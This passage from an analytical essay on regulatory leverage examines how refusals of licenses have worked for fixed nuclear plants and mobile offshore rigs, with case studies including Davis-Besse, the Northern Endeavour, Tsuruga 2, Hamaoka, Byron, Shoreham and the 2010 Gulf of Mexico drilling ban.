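NOPSEMA issued about one safety prohibition notice for every 67 inspections. This low rate could mean that operators comply early because they know what NOPSEMA could do, which would be a sign of leverage, or that the regulator is timid. NOPSEMA's other findings suggest that compliance is far from perfect. Three of its 19 inspections of structural integrity in 2025 led to enforcement, and its investigators found operators relying on degraded equipment and responding slowly to known problems.

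The tables do not show how many safety cases NOPSEMA refused, or whether it withdrew acceptance after any of the three notices. According to the 2025 performance report, NOPSEMA accepted 379 safety cases from 2021 to 2025, while the tables list 458 completed assessments for those years. The difference is 79, or about 17%. Some of these were probably rejections, but NOPSEMA does not label them, and the two counts may follow different rules. An operator may also have resubmitted a rejected case and had it accepted later. Even if all 79 were rejections, far fewer than 79 installations would have stood idle, because most assessments concern revisions, and an installation can keep working under its earlier safety case when NOPSEMA rejects a revision.

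### Firms that can do without the license

The main objection to the legal view is that a license binds only a company that needs to operate in the country that issued it. A rig owner with a contract elsewhere can finish or abandon the Australian job, notify NOPSEMA that the rig is no longer a regulated installation, and sail away, much as rigs left the Gulf of Mexico after 2010. Australia could still prosecute the owner for earlier breaches if the company kept a legal presence there. But its safety regulations apply only to work in waters under Australian control, so it could not use them to stop the rig from drilling off another country's coast.

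British nuclear law has a similar limit, since it does not require a license for a reactor that forms part of a means of transport, such as a ship. The Act has covered sites in the territorial sea since 2024, so ONR can regulate some reactors at sea, but the transport exemption remains. ONR expects to make a technical judgment case by case on whether the exemption applies.

The objection is much weaker against the oil company that holds the title, or against a utility whose customers are all in one country. Each needs something that only one state can grant, whoever owns the equipment. The two views differ on what a rig owner who could earn as much abroad would do. If the license alone were enough, the owner would meet the regulator's terms, but if location matters more, the owner will leave whenever meeting those terms costs more than the voyage. A legislature could try to close this gap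 with a ban that also applied to its own companies overseas, since international law allows states to regulate their nationals' conduct abroad. The British site license and the Australian safety case, however, apply only within the waters they cover.

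## The view that a finished plant ties the regulator's hands

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from Detroit. The design was a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) existed, issued a construction permit that August, although its own safety advisers had been noncommittal at best. Three labor unions objected because they feared that once the company had spent a fortune on the plant, the Commission would find it very hard to refuse permission to operate it.

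According to the hold-up argument, money already spent on a plant weakens the owner's position. The unions thought it would weaken the regulator's instead, because the regulator would have to answer for an expensive plant standing idle. If they were right, a regulator may be least willing to refuse permission when the owner has the most to lose.

### A reactor built at the company's own risk

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. Before granting the permit, the Commission had to find reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could operate at that site without undue risk. It could leave its definitive judgment on the final design until the company applied for the operating license. An appeals court ruled in 1960 that the Commission had to be equally sure at both steps, but the US Supreme Court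 reversed it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that reactor technology was changing fast, and that engineers might solve some problems during construction. The government and the company conceded that the law barred the Commission from considering the investment when deciding whether to grant an operating license. The company was building at its own risk and might never receive the license. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a firm could spend large sums and then be refused a license, and Congress had not changed the provision.

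Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought this unrealistic. When millions have been spent on a plant, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954 and proposed that the Commission complete its licensing procedure before construction began. He withdrew the amendment when the bill's manager assured him that a permit and a license were equivalent. Douglas read that exchange as proof that Congress wanted the safety question settled before construction, while the majority thought Humphrey had been asking only about hearings and other procedures.

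The majority described what the law allowed the Commission to consider, while Douglas predicted how officials would behave. The Commission let the reactor start up in 1963, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. This history doesn't show whether Douglas was right, since the Commission may have been swayed by the money already invested or may simply have misjudged the risk.

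### What a refusal costs the regulator

The formula for the firm's loss gives the most that an owner would concede to avoid a refusal, but it assumes that the regulator would carry the refusal out. A similar comparison applies to the regulator. Refusal is credible only if

H > E + J + C + B

H is the harm the refusal is expected to prevent. E is the value of the lost electricity or oil, J is the cost of lost jobs and local income, C is any clean-up cost to the state, and B is the blame officials expect for closing the plant. B can be negative, because officials who leave a plant running also get blamed if it fails. An accident elsewhere can therefore make refusals easier for years.

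The invented plant from the earlier example costs $5 billion to build and then earns $6 billion. Suppose those earnings roughly match the plant's value to the country, other costs are zero, and officials put the expected harm at $3 billion. Before construction, refusing the plant costs the country $1 billion, the $6 billion of benefits less the $5 billion of building costs. That is less than the expected harm, so officials should clearly refuse. After construction, refusing costs the full $6 billion, which is more than the expected harm, so the same officials would let the plant run. They can change their minds without being corrupt or confused about sunk costs, because the $5 billion is gone whatever they decide.

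An owner who understands this may hold out, because doubting the regulator's resolve reduces how much it will concede, just as weak enforcement does. But even if it sees only a fifty-fifty chance that the regulator will follow through, it will still concede up to $3 billion, far more than most repairs cost. The doubts therefore matter little when the demand is modest and the owner can afford it. They matter more when the repair is very expensive or no repair would be good enough, though regulators sometimes refuse finished reactors even then, as Japan's did in 2024.

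The law can also forbid the comparison. American nuclear law requires adequate protection of the public whatever it costs, so the NRC is not supposed to weigh $3 billion of harm against $6 billion of electricity. But officials have to judge whether protection is adequate, often on incomplete evidence, and the cost of a shutdown can affect how much evidence they ask for.

### Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, had only a few weeks of operation at stake in 2001. At another plant, engineers had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar plants to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting down, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order in November,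 but then compromised and let the plant run until February 16, 2002, with some extra precautions.

On March 7 the company discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the six-inch steel lid. Behind the hole, a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's cooling water. The lining was not designed to do this, and it had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

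The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay came largely from a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to have informally begun requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. The official in charge of reactor regulation told investigators that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it, even though the agency's lawyers had approved the draft.

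In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the Commission and accepted only part of one of the five findings. He wrote that the staff had agreed unanimously that waiting until February posed no significant safety concern, and that the inspection later found the tube cracks within the range they had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the hole in the lid, because nobody at the agency had known about it. He was sure that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date.

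One of the staff, a senior risk analyst, disputed the unanimity in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003). He describes a meeting where managers outnumbered technical reviewers. In a show of hands on whether to issue the order, the managers were against it and the reviewers for it. Everyone agreed that the reactor was unlikely to eject a tube before February 16, but Long did not accept that this ruled out a significant safety concern. He also found that the risk calculation was flawed because it judged the risk of the 47 extra days acceptable without counting the 150 days the plant had already run with the same risk since the NRC's request. Applied to those 150 days, the method would not have justified waiting even until December 31.

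Long's account suggests how momentum can keep a plant running without anyone openly putting money ahead of safety. Operators had inspected six similar plants and found all of them leaking, but nobody could prove that Davis-Besse was leaking until it shut down for inspection, and the regulator's managers doubted that they could order the shutdown without proof. Doubt is supposed to count against the firm in a permission regime, but here it helped the firm because the plant was already running and the regulator had to justify stopping it.

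GAO concluded that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so it used guidance written for license changes. It did not explain its reasoning for more than a year. GAO added that even a flawed, optimistic estimate put the risk above the level the agency generally accepts. The NRC (2004) called this last claim factually incorrect.

After the discovery, the regulator was much tougher. It kept Davis-Besse shut until March 2004, when FirstEnergy had replaced the lid and met the regulator's other requirements, and it fined the company more than $5 million. The plant was as expensive in 2002 as in 2001, so sunk capital alone cannot explain the earlier leniency. The visible damage had raised H and made officials more likely to be blamed for letting the plant run than for keeping it closed.

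### The Northern Endeavour

The regulator at Davis-Besse could at least count on a solvent owner to make repairs. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, had no such assurance with the *Northern Endeavour*, a 274-meter oil production and storage vessel moored permanently in the Timor Sea, about 550 kilometers northwest of Darwin.

The energy company Woodside began producing oil there in 1999. By 2015 output had fallen to about 2% of its peak, and Woodside started planning to close the fields. That September it agreed to sell them, along with the vessel, to Northern Oil & Gas Australia (NOGA), a small group with a single director whose previous interests were in onshore gas. *Offshore Petroleum (Laminaria and Corallina Decommissioning Cost Recovery Levy) Bill 2021*, Gibson's briefing for the Australian parliament, cites a report that Woodside paid NOGA US$16.5 million in cash and $5.4 million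 in services to take the assets. Woodside would have done so only if it expected the obligations to cost more than the remaining oil was worth.

NOPSEMA soon became worried about the vessel, particularly its serious corrosion. Over three years it issued two prohibition notices, three improvement notices and four general directions. On September 18, 2019, it decided that production had to stay shut down until NOGA fixed the problems. Two days later NOGA went into voluntary administration, an Australian insolvency procedure. It went into liquidation the following February, and the liquidator disclaimed the oil licenses, the vessel and the equipment on the seabed.

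This left NOPSEMA with nobody to regulate, since the titleholder and the registered operator were both gone. According to Gibson, NOPSEMA considered the vessel outside its regime from then on. The government hired the contractor that had run the vessel for NOGA to keep it safe without producing oil. By April 2021 the government had awarded contracts worth A$231 million, and had paid Woodside, the former owner, for advice on dismantling the site.

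The government recovers its costs from the rest of the industry. Since July 2021, companies with offshore production licenses have paid A$0.48 for every barrel of oil or its equivalent in gas. Chevron, which expected to pay the most, strongly opposed the levy. The industry association called it a terrible precedent because the companies paying had nothing to do with the site. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the levy raised about A$1.16 billion in its first three years. It must end by June 2030.

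In 2021, estimates of the full cost ranged from A$250 million to more than A$1 billion. *Northern Endeavour cleanup cost set to exceed $2b* (Milne, 2026) reports that the government has now spent A$1.5 billion on the first of three phases, which prepared the vessel, disconnected it and towed it to Denmark for recycling. The main contract alone grew from A$357 million to A$1.03 billion. Contractors still have to plug nine wells and remove the seabed equipment, and some people in the industry fear a total above A$2.5 billion. At its recent pace, the levy would cover that by about 2028, so other oil companies will probably pay instead of taxpayers.

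### Leaving through insolvency

Nobody overturned the refusal, and production stopped for good. But the regulator had little leverage, because it wanted a repaired vessel and a responsible operator and got neither. The company responsible for the vessel disappeared, and the vessel stayed where it was. Owners can abandon an installation even when they cannot move it.

Clean-up costs make this kind of exit more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an old platform will earn another $100 million, needs an $80 million repair to keep running, and will cost $500 million to remove. A large oil company must pay for the removal whether or not it makes the repair, so it makes the repair and ends up $20 million better off. If the owner is a company with no other assets, the removal bill will use up that $20 million. Its shareholders then have no reason to fund the repair, unless they expect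 to take the profits out before the bill arrives. They can lose only what they have invested, however large the company's obligations are.

Old installations also tend to end up with the owners most likely to do this. Watters (2026) argues in *When the worst-case scenario unfolds* that assets near the end of their lives attract buyers with less capital and fewer other businesses. Most countries require oil companies to dismantle their equipment, but few require them to save for it.

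A regulator that foresees an insolvency may hesitate to close an installation, because closure could shift the clean-up bill from the owner to the public. NOPSEMA still shut the *Northern Endeavour* after three years of warnings, and the senator Rex Patrick argued that it had done so too soon. The shutdown is evidence against the strongest version of the view that officials cannot bring themselves to close a finished plant. However, the vessel supplied no city with electricity and had little oil left to produce, so closing a large power station would be harder.

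### Pressure to approve faster

American officials have more reason to worry about lost electricity now than at the time of Davis-Besse, because AI data centers need a great deal of power. In a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf note that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this mismatch has put regulators under unprecedented pressure to relax established approaches to radiation safety. They also see a potential conflict of interest where AI companies invest in the firms that will supply their reactors.

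In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to license reactors faster and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new ones. Reviews had sometimes taken five years (Fletcher, 2026, *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*). In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules to carry out the order (Law360). NRC chairman Ho Nieh has said that regulators must act more quickly because demand for power is soaring, but he has also defended the agency's independence (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

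The administration also opened a route that starts outside the NRC. The president directed the Department of Energy to authorize three advanced reactors itself, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had met the goal, and a fourth reactor followed at Idaho National Laboratory over the holiday weekend (Patel, in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, 2026). These are demonstration reactors, and the fourth ran at essentially zero power. A company still needs an NRC license to sell electricity commercially, but a rule the NRC completed in October lets it support its application with data from reactors that the Energy or War Department authorized. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) says that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify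 any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

Real test data should make a safety review better as well as quicker. But the company now comes to the NRC with a working reactor that another part of the government has approved and publicly celebrated, so some of the momentum Douglas described may build up before the NRC receives an application. The government also plans to lend $17.5 billion for ten large reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline*), so the Treasury could lose money too if the NRC later refused to let one of them run.

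So far this pressure has mostly concerned permission to build. In September the NRC issued the country's first construction permit for a small modular reactor, to the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (Rowe, in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*, 2026). In November it approved construction of four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, after its staff finished the safety review a month early. Quick approval is not evidence of a careless review, and the NRC attributes the speed to a dedicated team and close work with the applicant. The NRC will face a harder test if one of these plants is complete and its staff have doubts about letting it run.

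The pressure may also outlast the current administration. In September, a House committee unanimously advanced six nuclear bills on subjects including hearings, staffing and technical review. Finan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that the reforms will last only if they make licensing more efficient while preserving safety oversight and public confidence.

### Refusing early and collecting money in advance

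Governments can reduce the problem by refusing earlier. Before construction, nobody works at the plant or depends on its electricity, so a refusal does little harm to anyone except the applicant. Since 1989 the NRC has offered a combined license, which settles most safety questions before construction and leaves the agency mainly to check that the company built what it promised. British hold points spread the decision over several stages. The drawback, which Brennan identified, is that regulators know least about a new design at the beginning.

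The two-step permit also remains in use. The permit for the Dow site "does not authorize operation" (August, 2026, *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*), and Dow has not yet committed to building the plant. The NRC could still refuse an operating license after Dow had spent the money on construction, as its predecessor could have at Lagoona Beach.

Insolvency needs a different remedy. A government can require the owner to post a bond, which the owner forfeits if it fails to clean up, or to pay into a decommissioning fund while the installation is earning money. American reactor owners already have to set money aside in this way. If the owner of the invented platform had paid the $500 million removal cost in advance, its shareholders would keep the $20 million gain from the repair and so have a reason to make it. The regulator could also close the platform without the state having to pay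 for its removal, so C in the regulator's comparison would fall to zero.

A bond will not cover the clean-up if it is based on too low an estimate. One set at the lowest 2021 estimate for the *Northern Endeavour* would have covered about an eighth of a A$2 billion clean-up. Larger bonds tie up capital and may discourage investment or keep small firms out, although keeping out firms that cannot afford the clean-up is partly the purpose. Australia has relied more on trailing liability, which gives a seller like Woodside a reason to care whether its buyer can pay. The 2021 amendments that expanded trailing liability also require government approval for a change in control of a company that holds an offshore title.

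None of this would have helped much at Davis-Besse, where the owner was solvent and removing the plant was not at issue. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, so that staff would not have to improvise a standard while the owner pressed for more time. The NRC disagreed with the recommendation.

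## How refusals of fixed plants and mobile rigs have turned out

The hold-up view predicts that owners of fixed plants will do a great deal to satisfy the regulator, while rig owners with work abroad will leave. The legal view predicts that rig owners will comply too. The view that a finished plant constrains the regulator predicts that regulators will rarely refuse one and will tend to back down when they do. Two Japanese plants, two American plants and the 2010 ban on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico allow a rough test of these predictions.

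### Tsuruga 2

Japan's reactors all stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Since 2013, an owner who wants to restart a reactor has had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a regulator created after the accident, that the reactor meets stricter safety standards. On November 13, 2024, the NRA rejected a reactor for the first time: Tsuruga 2, a 1,160-megawatt unit in Fukui Prefecture that had been idle since May 2011.

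The standards forbid reactor buildings above an active fault, defined here as one that might have moved in roughly the last 120,000 years. The NRA could not rule out that a fault about 300 meters north of the reactor had moved in that time, or that it continued beneath the reactor building. According to JAIF's *NRA Determines That Tsuruga-2 Does Not Meet Regulatory Standards* (2024), an article from Japan's nuclear industry association, one commissioner explained that the applicant must show compliance on every item, and that a single failure forces a refusal. Doubt therefore counted against the firm, as it is supposed to in a permission regime, whereas it had helped the owner of Davis-Besse, where the reactor was already running.

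The refusal came years after expert panels had concluded, in 2013 and again in 2015, that the fault under the reactor was active (World Nuclear News, *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*, 2024). The owner, Japan Atomic Power, disputed the findings and applied for a restart in November 2015. The NRA suspended its review twice because of the company's paperwork, which at one stage contained more than 1,000 errors and data the company had rewritten without approval.

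Japan Atomic Power planned about two years of further surveys from September 2025, including deep drilling and an excavation down to bedrock, to show that the fault is old enough and stops short of the reactor (JAIF). It then intends to apply again. The hold-up view predicts this persistence, because the company has no other use for the reactor and cannot make its case at another site.

However, the company is under less financial pressure than most owners. Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan's nuclear regulator rejects Tsuruga NPP restart over seismic safety concerns* reports that five large power companies pay the company about ¥90 billion ($585 million) a year, although none of its reactors is producing electricity. This income lets the company wait, and may also give it a reason to keep applying, since its customers would find it harder to justify the payments if it had no prospect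 of generating again. The NRA cannot force the owner to dismantle the reactor. Its chairman said there was no immediate need for such an order because the spent fuel was being cooled safely, according to ABC News' *Japanese regulators disqualify a reactor under post-Fukushima safety standards*.

The Tsuruga 2 decision counts against the strongest version of the tied-hands view. Japan's regulator refused the finished reactor even though the government had adopted a policy of maximizing nuclear power in 2022. But the reactor had already been off for 13 years, and its customers had found other electricity, so the refusal took away only the hope of a restart. Officials would probably have found it much harder to stop the reactor while it was supplying a city.

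Other Japanese owners have mostly obtained permission. JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) lists 33 operable reactors as of August 7. Owners had applied to restart 25 of them, and the NRA had approved 18 and refused one. Fifteen of the approved reactors were back in commercial operation. Many reviews took years, and owners had to pay for extensive safety work before their reactors could pass, so one refusal in 19 decisions does not necessarily mean the regulator is lenient.

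The NRA has also stopped reactors that were running. Its standards require each plant to add a backup facility for surviving a terrorist attack within five years of approval of the main construction plan. When several owners fell behind, the NRA decided in April 2019 not to extend the deadline. Kyushu Electric shut its Sendai 1 reactor in March 2020 and Sendai 2 two months later. It restarted them around the end of the year, after finishing the facilities. This is better evidence than Tsuruga 2 that a regulator can make the owner of a valuable working plant comply. Compliance was easier to get because the NRA had set a fixed deadline in advance and asked for something the owner could build.

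### Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, in an area exposed to very large earthquakes. In May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the company to stop the plant's reactors. He had no legal power to order a shutdown, but the company complied within days. It later built a 22-meter sea wall and applied to restart Hamaoka 4 in 2014 and Hamaoka 3 in 2015.

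A central part of the review was the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must be able to withstand. A higher figure can mean more strengthening work and more delay. In 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it would run 20 earthquake simulations and use the one closest to their average. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it had at first generated many sets of 20 and submitted the set it preferred. Later it chose the simulation it wanted and picked 19 others to make that one look average.

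Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest set of simulations would average 100 units of shaking. The company could choose a simulation of 80, then add 19 others in the 70s and 80s so that the set averaged 80. The chosen simulation would then look typical, and a reviewer who saw only those 20 could not detect the problem. Chubu had a contractor select favorable data from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000 (Nuclear Engineering International).

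The NRA described Chubu's ground motion as "generally appropriate" in 2023. It learned of the deception only from an outside tip in February 2025. After the NRA began questioning Chubu that May, the company rewrote data linked to the selection, affecting 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. Chubu made the misconduct public on January 5, 2026, and the NRA suspended the review two days later.

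An independent committee reported in September that the falsification had begun by about 2012. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), staff had felt pressured by senior management over the delayed restart, and managers had dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. Chubu then withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. The NRA therefore never had to formally reject the applications, but the effect is the same because the reactors cannot run without its approval.

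In October Chubu Electric announced a special loss of about ¥380 billion, which turned an expected annual profit of ¥160 billion into an expected loss of ¥21.5 billion (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). On November 6 the industry minister ordered the company to reform. Its plan, submitted on November 26, contains 36 measures, including checks by outside experts on future ground-motion calculations (日本時事新聞, *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請*, 2026). Chubu also asked seven former executives to return part of their pay. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the company still has no plans to dismantle the two reactors and intends to apply again.

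A mobile firm would have had less reason to make all these concessions, so the aftermath fits the hold-up view. The years before it fit less well, because an owner may find it cheaper to deceive the regulator than to satisfy it. Suppose an honest earthquake figure would force the owner of the hypothetical $5 billion plant to spend $1 billion on strengthening, and the owner would lose all $6 billion of future earnings if a false figure were discovered. Deception is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in six. The longer an expensive plant stands idle, the more its managers want a favorable answer, and at Hamaoka the people preparing the data came under that pressure.

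### Byron

On January 13, 1984, a licensing board of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, denied Commonwealth Edison an operating license for its plant at Byron, Illinois, where the first of two reactors was nearly finished. No board had previously denied a license to a plant so close to completion. The company won seven of the eight disputed issues, according to an NRC (1984) staff filing, but lost on quality assurance, the system of inspections and records meant to show that contractors have built a plant as designed.

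The company appealed, and in May an NRC appeal board sent the case back for further hearings on a program in which the company had rechecked work that its contractors' inspectors had already passed. On October 16 the licensing board set aside its own denial and authorized the license. Two weeks later the company received permission to load fuel and test the reactor at low power, and the NRC approved the full operating license on February 12, 1985.

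Whether this refusal failed depends on whether the company supplied, between January and October, the proof that the board had found missing. If it did, the case resembles Peach Bottom, where the regulator lifted its ban after the operator met its terms. The plant's opponents argued that the recheck could not make up for the earlier failures, that the board had relied heavily on evidence from the plant's own engineering firm while excluding the opponents' own, and that nobody had commissioned an independent evaluation of the defects. The licensing board accepted the company's evidence, much of which the company had produced itself, so politics alone does not explain the reversal.

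Justice Douglas had warned that money spent on a plant would create momentum toward a license. The Byron record shows that the owner of a finished plant has a procedural advantage, though not that money influenced the decision. After a refusal, the plant is still standing and the company can return with better evidence, whereas a license usually settles the matter. A fixed site keeps the owner under the regulator's authority, but it also gives the owner a reason to try again. Japan Atomic Power and Chubu, which both plan to reapply, are relying on the same procedural advantage.

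### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $5.5 billion on the Shoreham reactor, roughly 60 miles east of Manhattan, and never sold electricity from it commercially. The main obstacle was an NRC requirement, introduced after the Three Mile Island accident, that a new reactor have an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles. Such plans normally depended on local police and other officials. In February 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part. Governor Mario Cuomo of New York supported the county.

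The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and carry out other emergency tasks. A state court ruled in 1985 that the company had no authority to exercise these police powers. An NRC licensing board had issued its decision on low-power testing in October 1984, and the company received a license to run the reactor at up to 5% of full power in July 1985. During testing, the reactor produced about as much energy in total as it would have in two days at full power.

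The NRC then relaxed the requirement in 1987 so that a utility's own plan could be sufficient, on the assumption that officials who refused to plan would still help in a real emergency. A federal appeals court upheld the change in *Massachusetts v. United States* (1988). The assumption may well be correct, since few sheriffs would ignore a nuclear accident. But the timing supports Douglas's prediction, because the agency changed the rule when two expensive, finished plants could not satisfy it. These were Shoreham and New Hampshire's Seabrook, where neighboring Massachusetts had refused to join the planning.

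Shoreham received its full-power license in April 1989, after its owner had already agreed to give the plant up. Under a settlement with the state, the company would transfer the reactor to a public authority for $1 in return for a series of electricity price increases. Customers ended up paying most of the cost of the plant, which had hardly run. New York's highest court upheld the deal in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Cuomo* (1991), and the authority finished dismantling the reactor in 1994.

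Seabrook faced the same kind of local opposition as Shoreham but began commercial operation in 1990. An important difference was who controlled the owner's income. New York regulated the Long Island Lighting Company's prices, and its utility commission had already ruled that about $1.4 billion of the spending on Shoreham was imprudent. The company depended on the state for its recovery, so the state could offer it terms for giving up the plant. Massachusetts had no comparable power over Seabrook's main owner, a New Hampshire utility, and New Hampshire's government wanted the plant.

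Shoreham fits the legal view poorly, because the company eventually got the license and still did not run the plant. It fits the hold-up view better, although the state had to pay as well as threaten the company. The reactor's opponents lived near it and would have suffered from an accident. The risk of local harm probably mattered more here than at any of the other plants, because it gave county and state officials a reason to resist a federal regulator that was ready to license the plant. The nearby school district had much to lose from the closure because it drew most of its tax revenue from the plant.

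### The 2010 drilling ban

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. In late May, the Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. The order stopped work on 33 rigs, but existing wells kept producing oil.

A federal judge blocked the ban on June 22, finding that the department had not justified such a broad order. The department issued a new one on July 12, with a longer explanation and a different definition of the drilling it covered. Almost no drilling resumed in between, because companies expected the government to try again and did not want to start wells they might have to abandon. The department lifted the ban on October 12, about seven weeks early. But companies still needed permits under stricter rules, and the department did not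 approve the first new deepwater well of the kind it had banned until February 28, 2011.

The interruption was supposed to last six months, but for the rig owners it lasted at least nine. Two of the 33 rigs had left after nearly two months, and about ten had gone by July 2011, mostly to Africa and South America.

Diamond Offshore's *Ocean Endeavor* was the first rig to leave, going to Egypt in July 2010. Diamond expected up to about $100 million from a contract running through June 2011, or roughly $280,000 a day. At that rate, a rig idle without pay for six months would lose about $50 million in revenue. Devon Energy, the oil company that had hired the rig in the Gulf, also paid Diamond about $31 million to end its contract early. Devon had decided before the spill to sell its offshore business, so the ban was not its only reason for letting the rig go.

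Two-thirds of the rigs stayed, which is surprising if rigs can earn this much abroad. One reason is that many were still under contract, and some oil companies paid reduced rates to keep them available. The voyage could take weeks, during which the owner might earn little. The world market was also weaker than before the 2008 financial crisis, and shipyards were delivering new rigs that competed for the same work. For many owners, A in the loss formula, the value of operating elsewhere, was therefore well below V. Owners may also have believed the government's original six-month estimate, and an owner who expects a ban to end soon has little reason to move a rig overseas, even if that expectation repeatedly proves wrong.

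The departures did little lasting damage to drilling in the Gulf. By about the end of 2012, the number of rigs had returned to roughly its level before the spill. Oil prices were high, the department was issuing permits again, and the Gulf still had large undeveloped fields. Some of the arriving rigs were new, and others were returning. A rig owner's threat to leave is therefore weaker over several years than over several months, if the country has oil that companies want to drill for.

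### Rig owners and leaseholders

The ban affected drilling contractors and oil companies differently. A contractor such as Diamond owned its rig and could hire it out wherever there was demand. An oil company held a US government lease that let it drill only in a particular area of the seabed, and it would lose the lease if it did not begin developing the area in time. The government later extended some leases to make up for the delay.

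Ensco could earn money from its rig *8503* even while Cobalt International Energy, which had hired it to explore Cobalt's leases in the Gulf, waited for permits from the US government. During the wait, another oil company, Tullow, used the rig off French Guiana, where it found oil in 2011. The rig was back drilling for Cobalt in the Gulf the next year.

The leaseholders made the larger concessions. The new rules required a company to show it could contain an underwater blowout as well as try to prevent one. In July 2010, while the ban was still in force, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to build a shared containment system. Noble Energy, which received the first new permit in February 2011, had arranged access to another system. These companies' leases and discoveries in the Gulf would be worth very little to them if they could not drill.

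However, a large oil company can take its future investment elsewhere, as happened in Canada in the 1980s. A government that makes drilling too expensive may therefore attract fewer bidders for new leases, but a company's existing leases still depend on that government's permission.

### Applying the three tests

The table applies the three tests for whether a refusal holds. The Gulf ban has two rows because the results differ for leaseholders and rig owners.

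| Refusal | Activity stopped? | Same firm resumed it elsewhere? | Overturned or bypassed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuruga 2, 2024 | Yes, idle since 2011 | No | No, though the owner plans to reapply |
| Hamaoka 3 and 4, 2026 | Yes, idle since 2011 or earlier | No | No, though the owner plans to reapply |
| Byron, 1984 | Yes, for nine months | No | Yes, after an appeal and new evidence |
| Shoreham, 1983 onward | Yes, apart from low-power tests | No | The NRC allowed operation, but the state's settlement prevented it |
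| Gulf ban, leaseholders | Yes, until new permits | Not on the same fields | A court blocked the first order, but a second replaced it |
| Gulf ban, rig owners | Yes, in the Gulf | Yes, for about 10 of 33 rigs by July 2011 | As for leaseholders |

Hamaoka counts as a refusal only in substance, because the NRA suspended its review and the company withdrew before any ruling. Shoreham fits the category even less well, because the county and the state blocked a plant that the safety regulator was willing to license.

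None of the fixed plants failed the second test. That is partly true by definition, since nobody can move a reactor, but their owners could have built replacements abroad and did not. A utility's customers are tied to its region, so it gains little from generating power on another continent. The rigs are the only installations in the table that failed this test, although their operators were as subject to US law as the utilities were. The hold-up view explains this better than the legal view does. But none of the rigs, whether they left or stayed, drilled in violation of the ban. The law therefore did stop the work in American waters, though the market abroad determined how many owners waited.

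The evidence for the tied-hands view is mixed. Regulators have refused finished plants, and in Japan they did so even though the government wanted more nuclear power. The NRC's conduct over Shoreham fits the view much better. The Japanese reactors were already idle when the NRA had to decide, so it could keep them off by withholding approval. Whether a regulator refuses a plant may depend more on what it must do to keep the plant shut than on how much the owner has spent.

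### Regulation and trade in mobile industries

A few cases cannot show how mobility affects firms in general. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, uses a much larger sample, covering American manufacturing and trade from 1978 to 1992. It studies pollution rules rather than safety licenses. Most earlier studies had found little sign that strict pollution rules pushed production abroad, although economists had long expected this. The three economists suspected that averaging across all industries had obscured an effect in the industries that could move.

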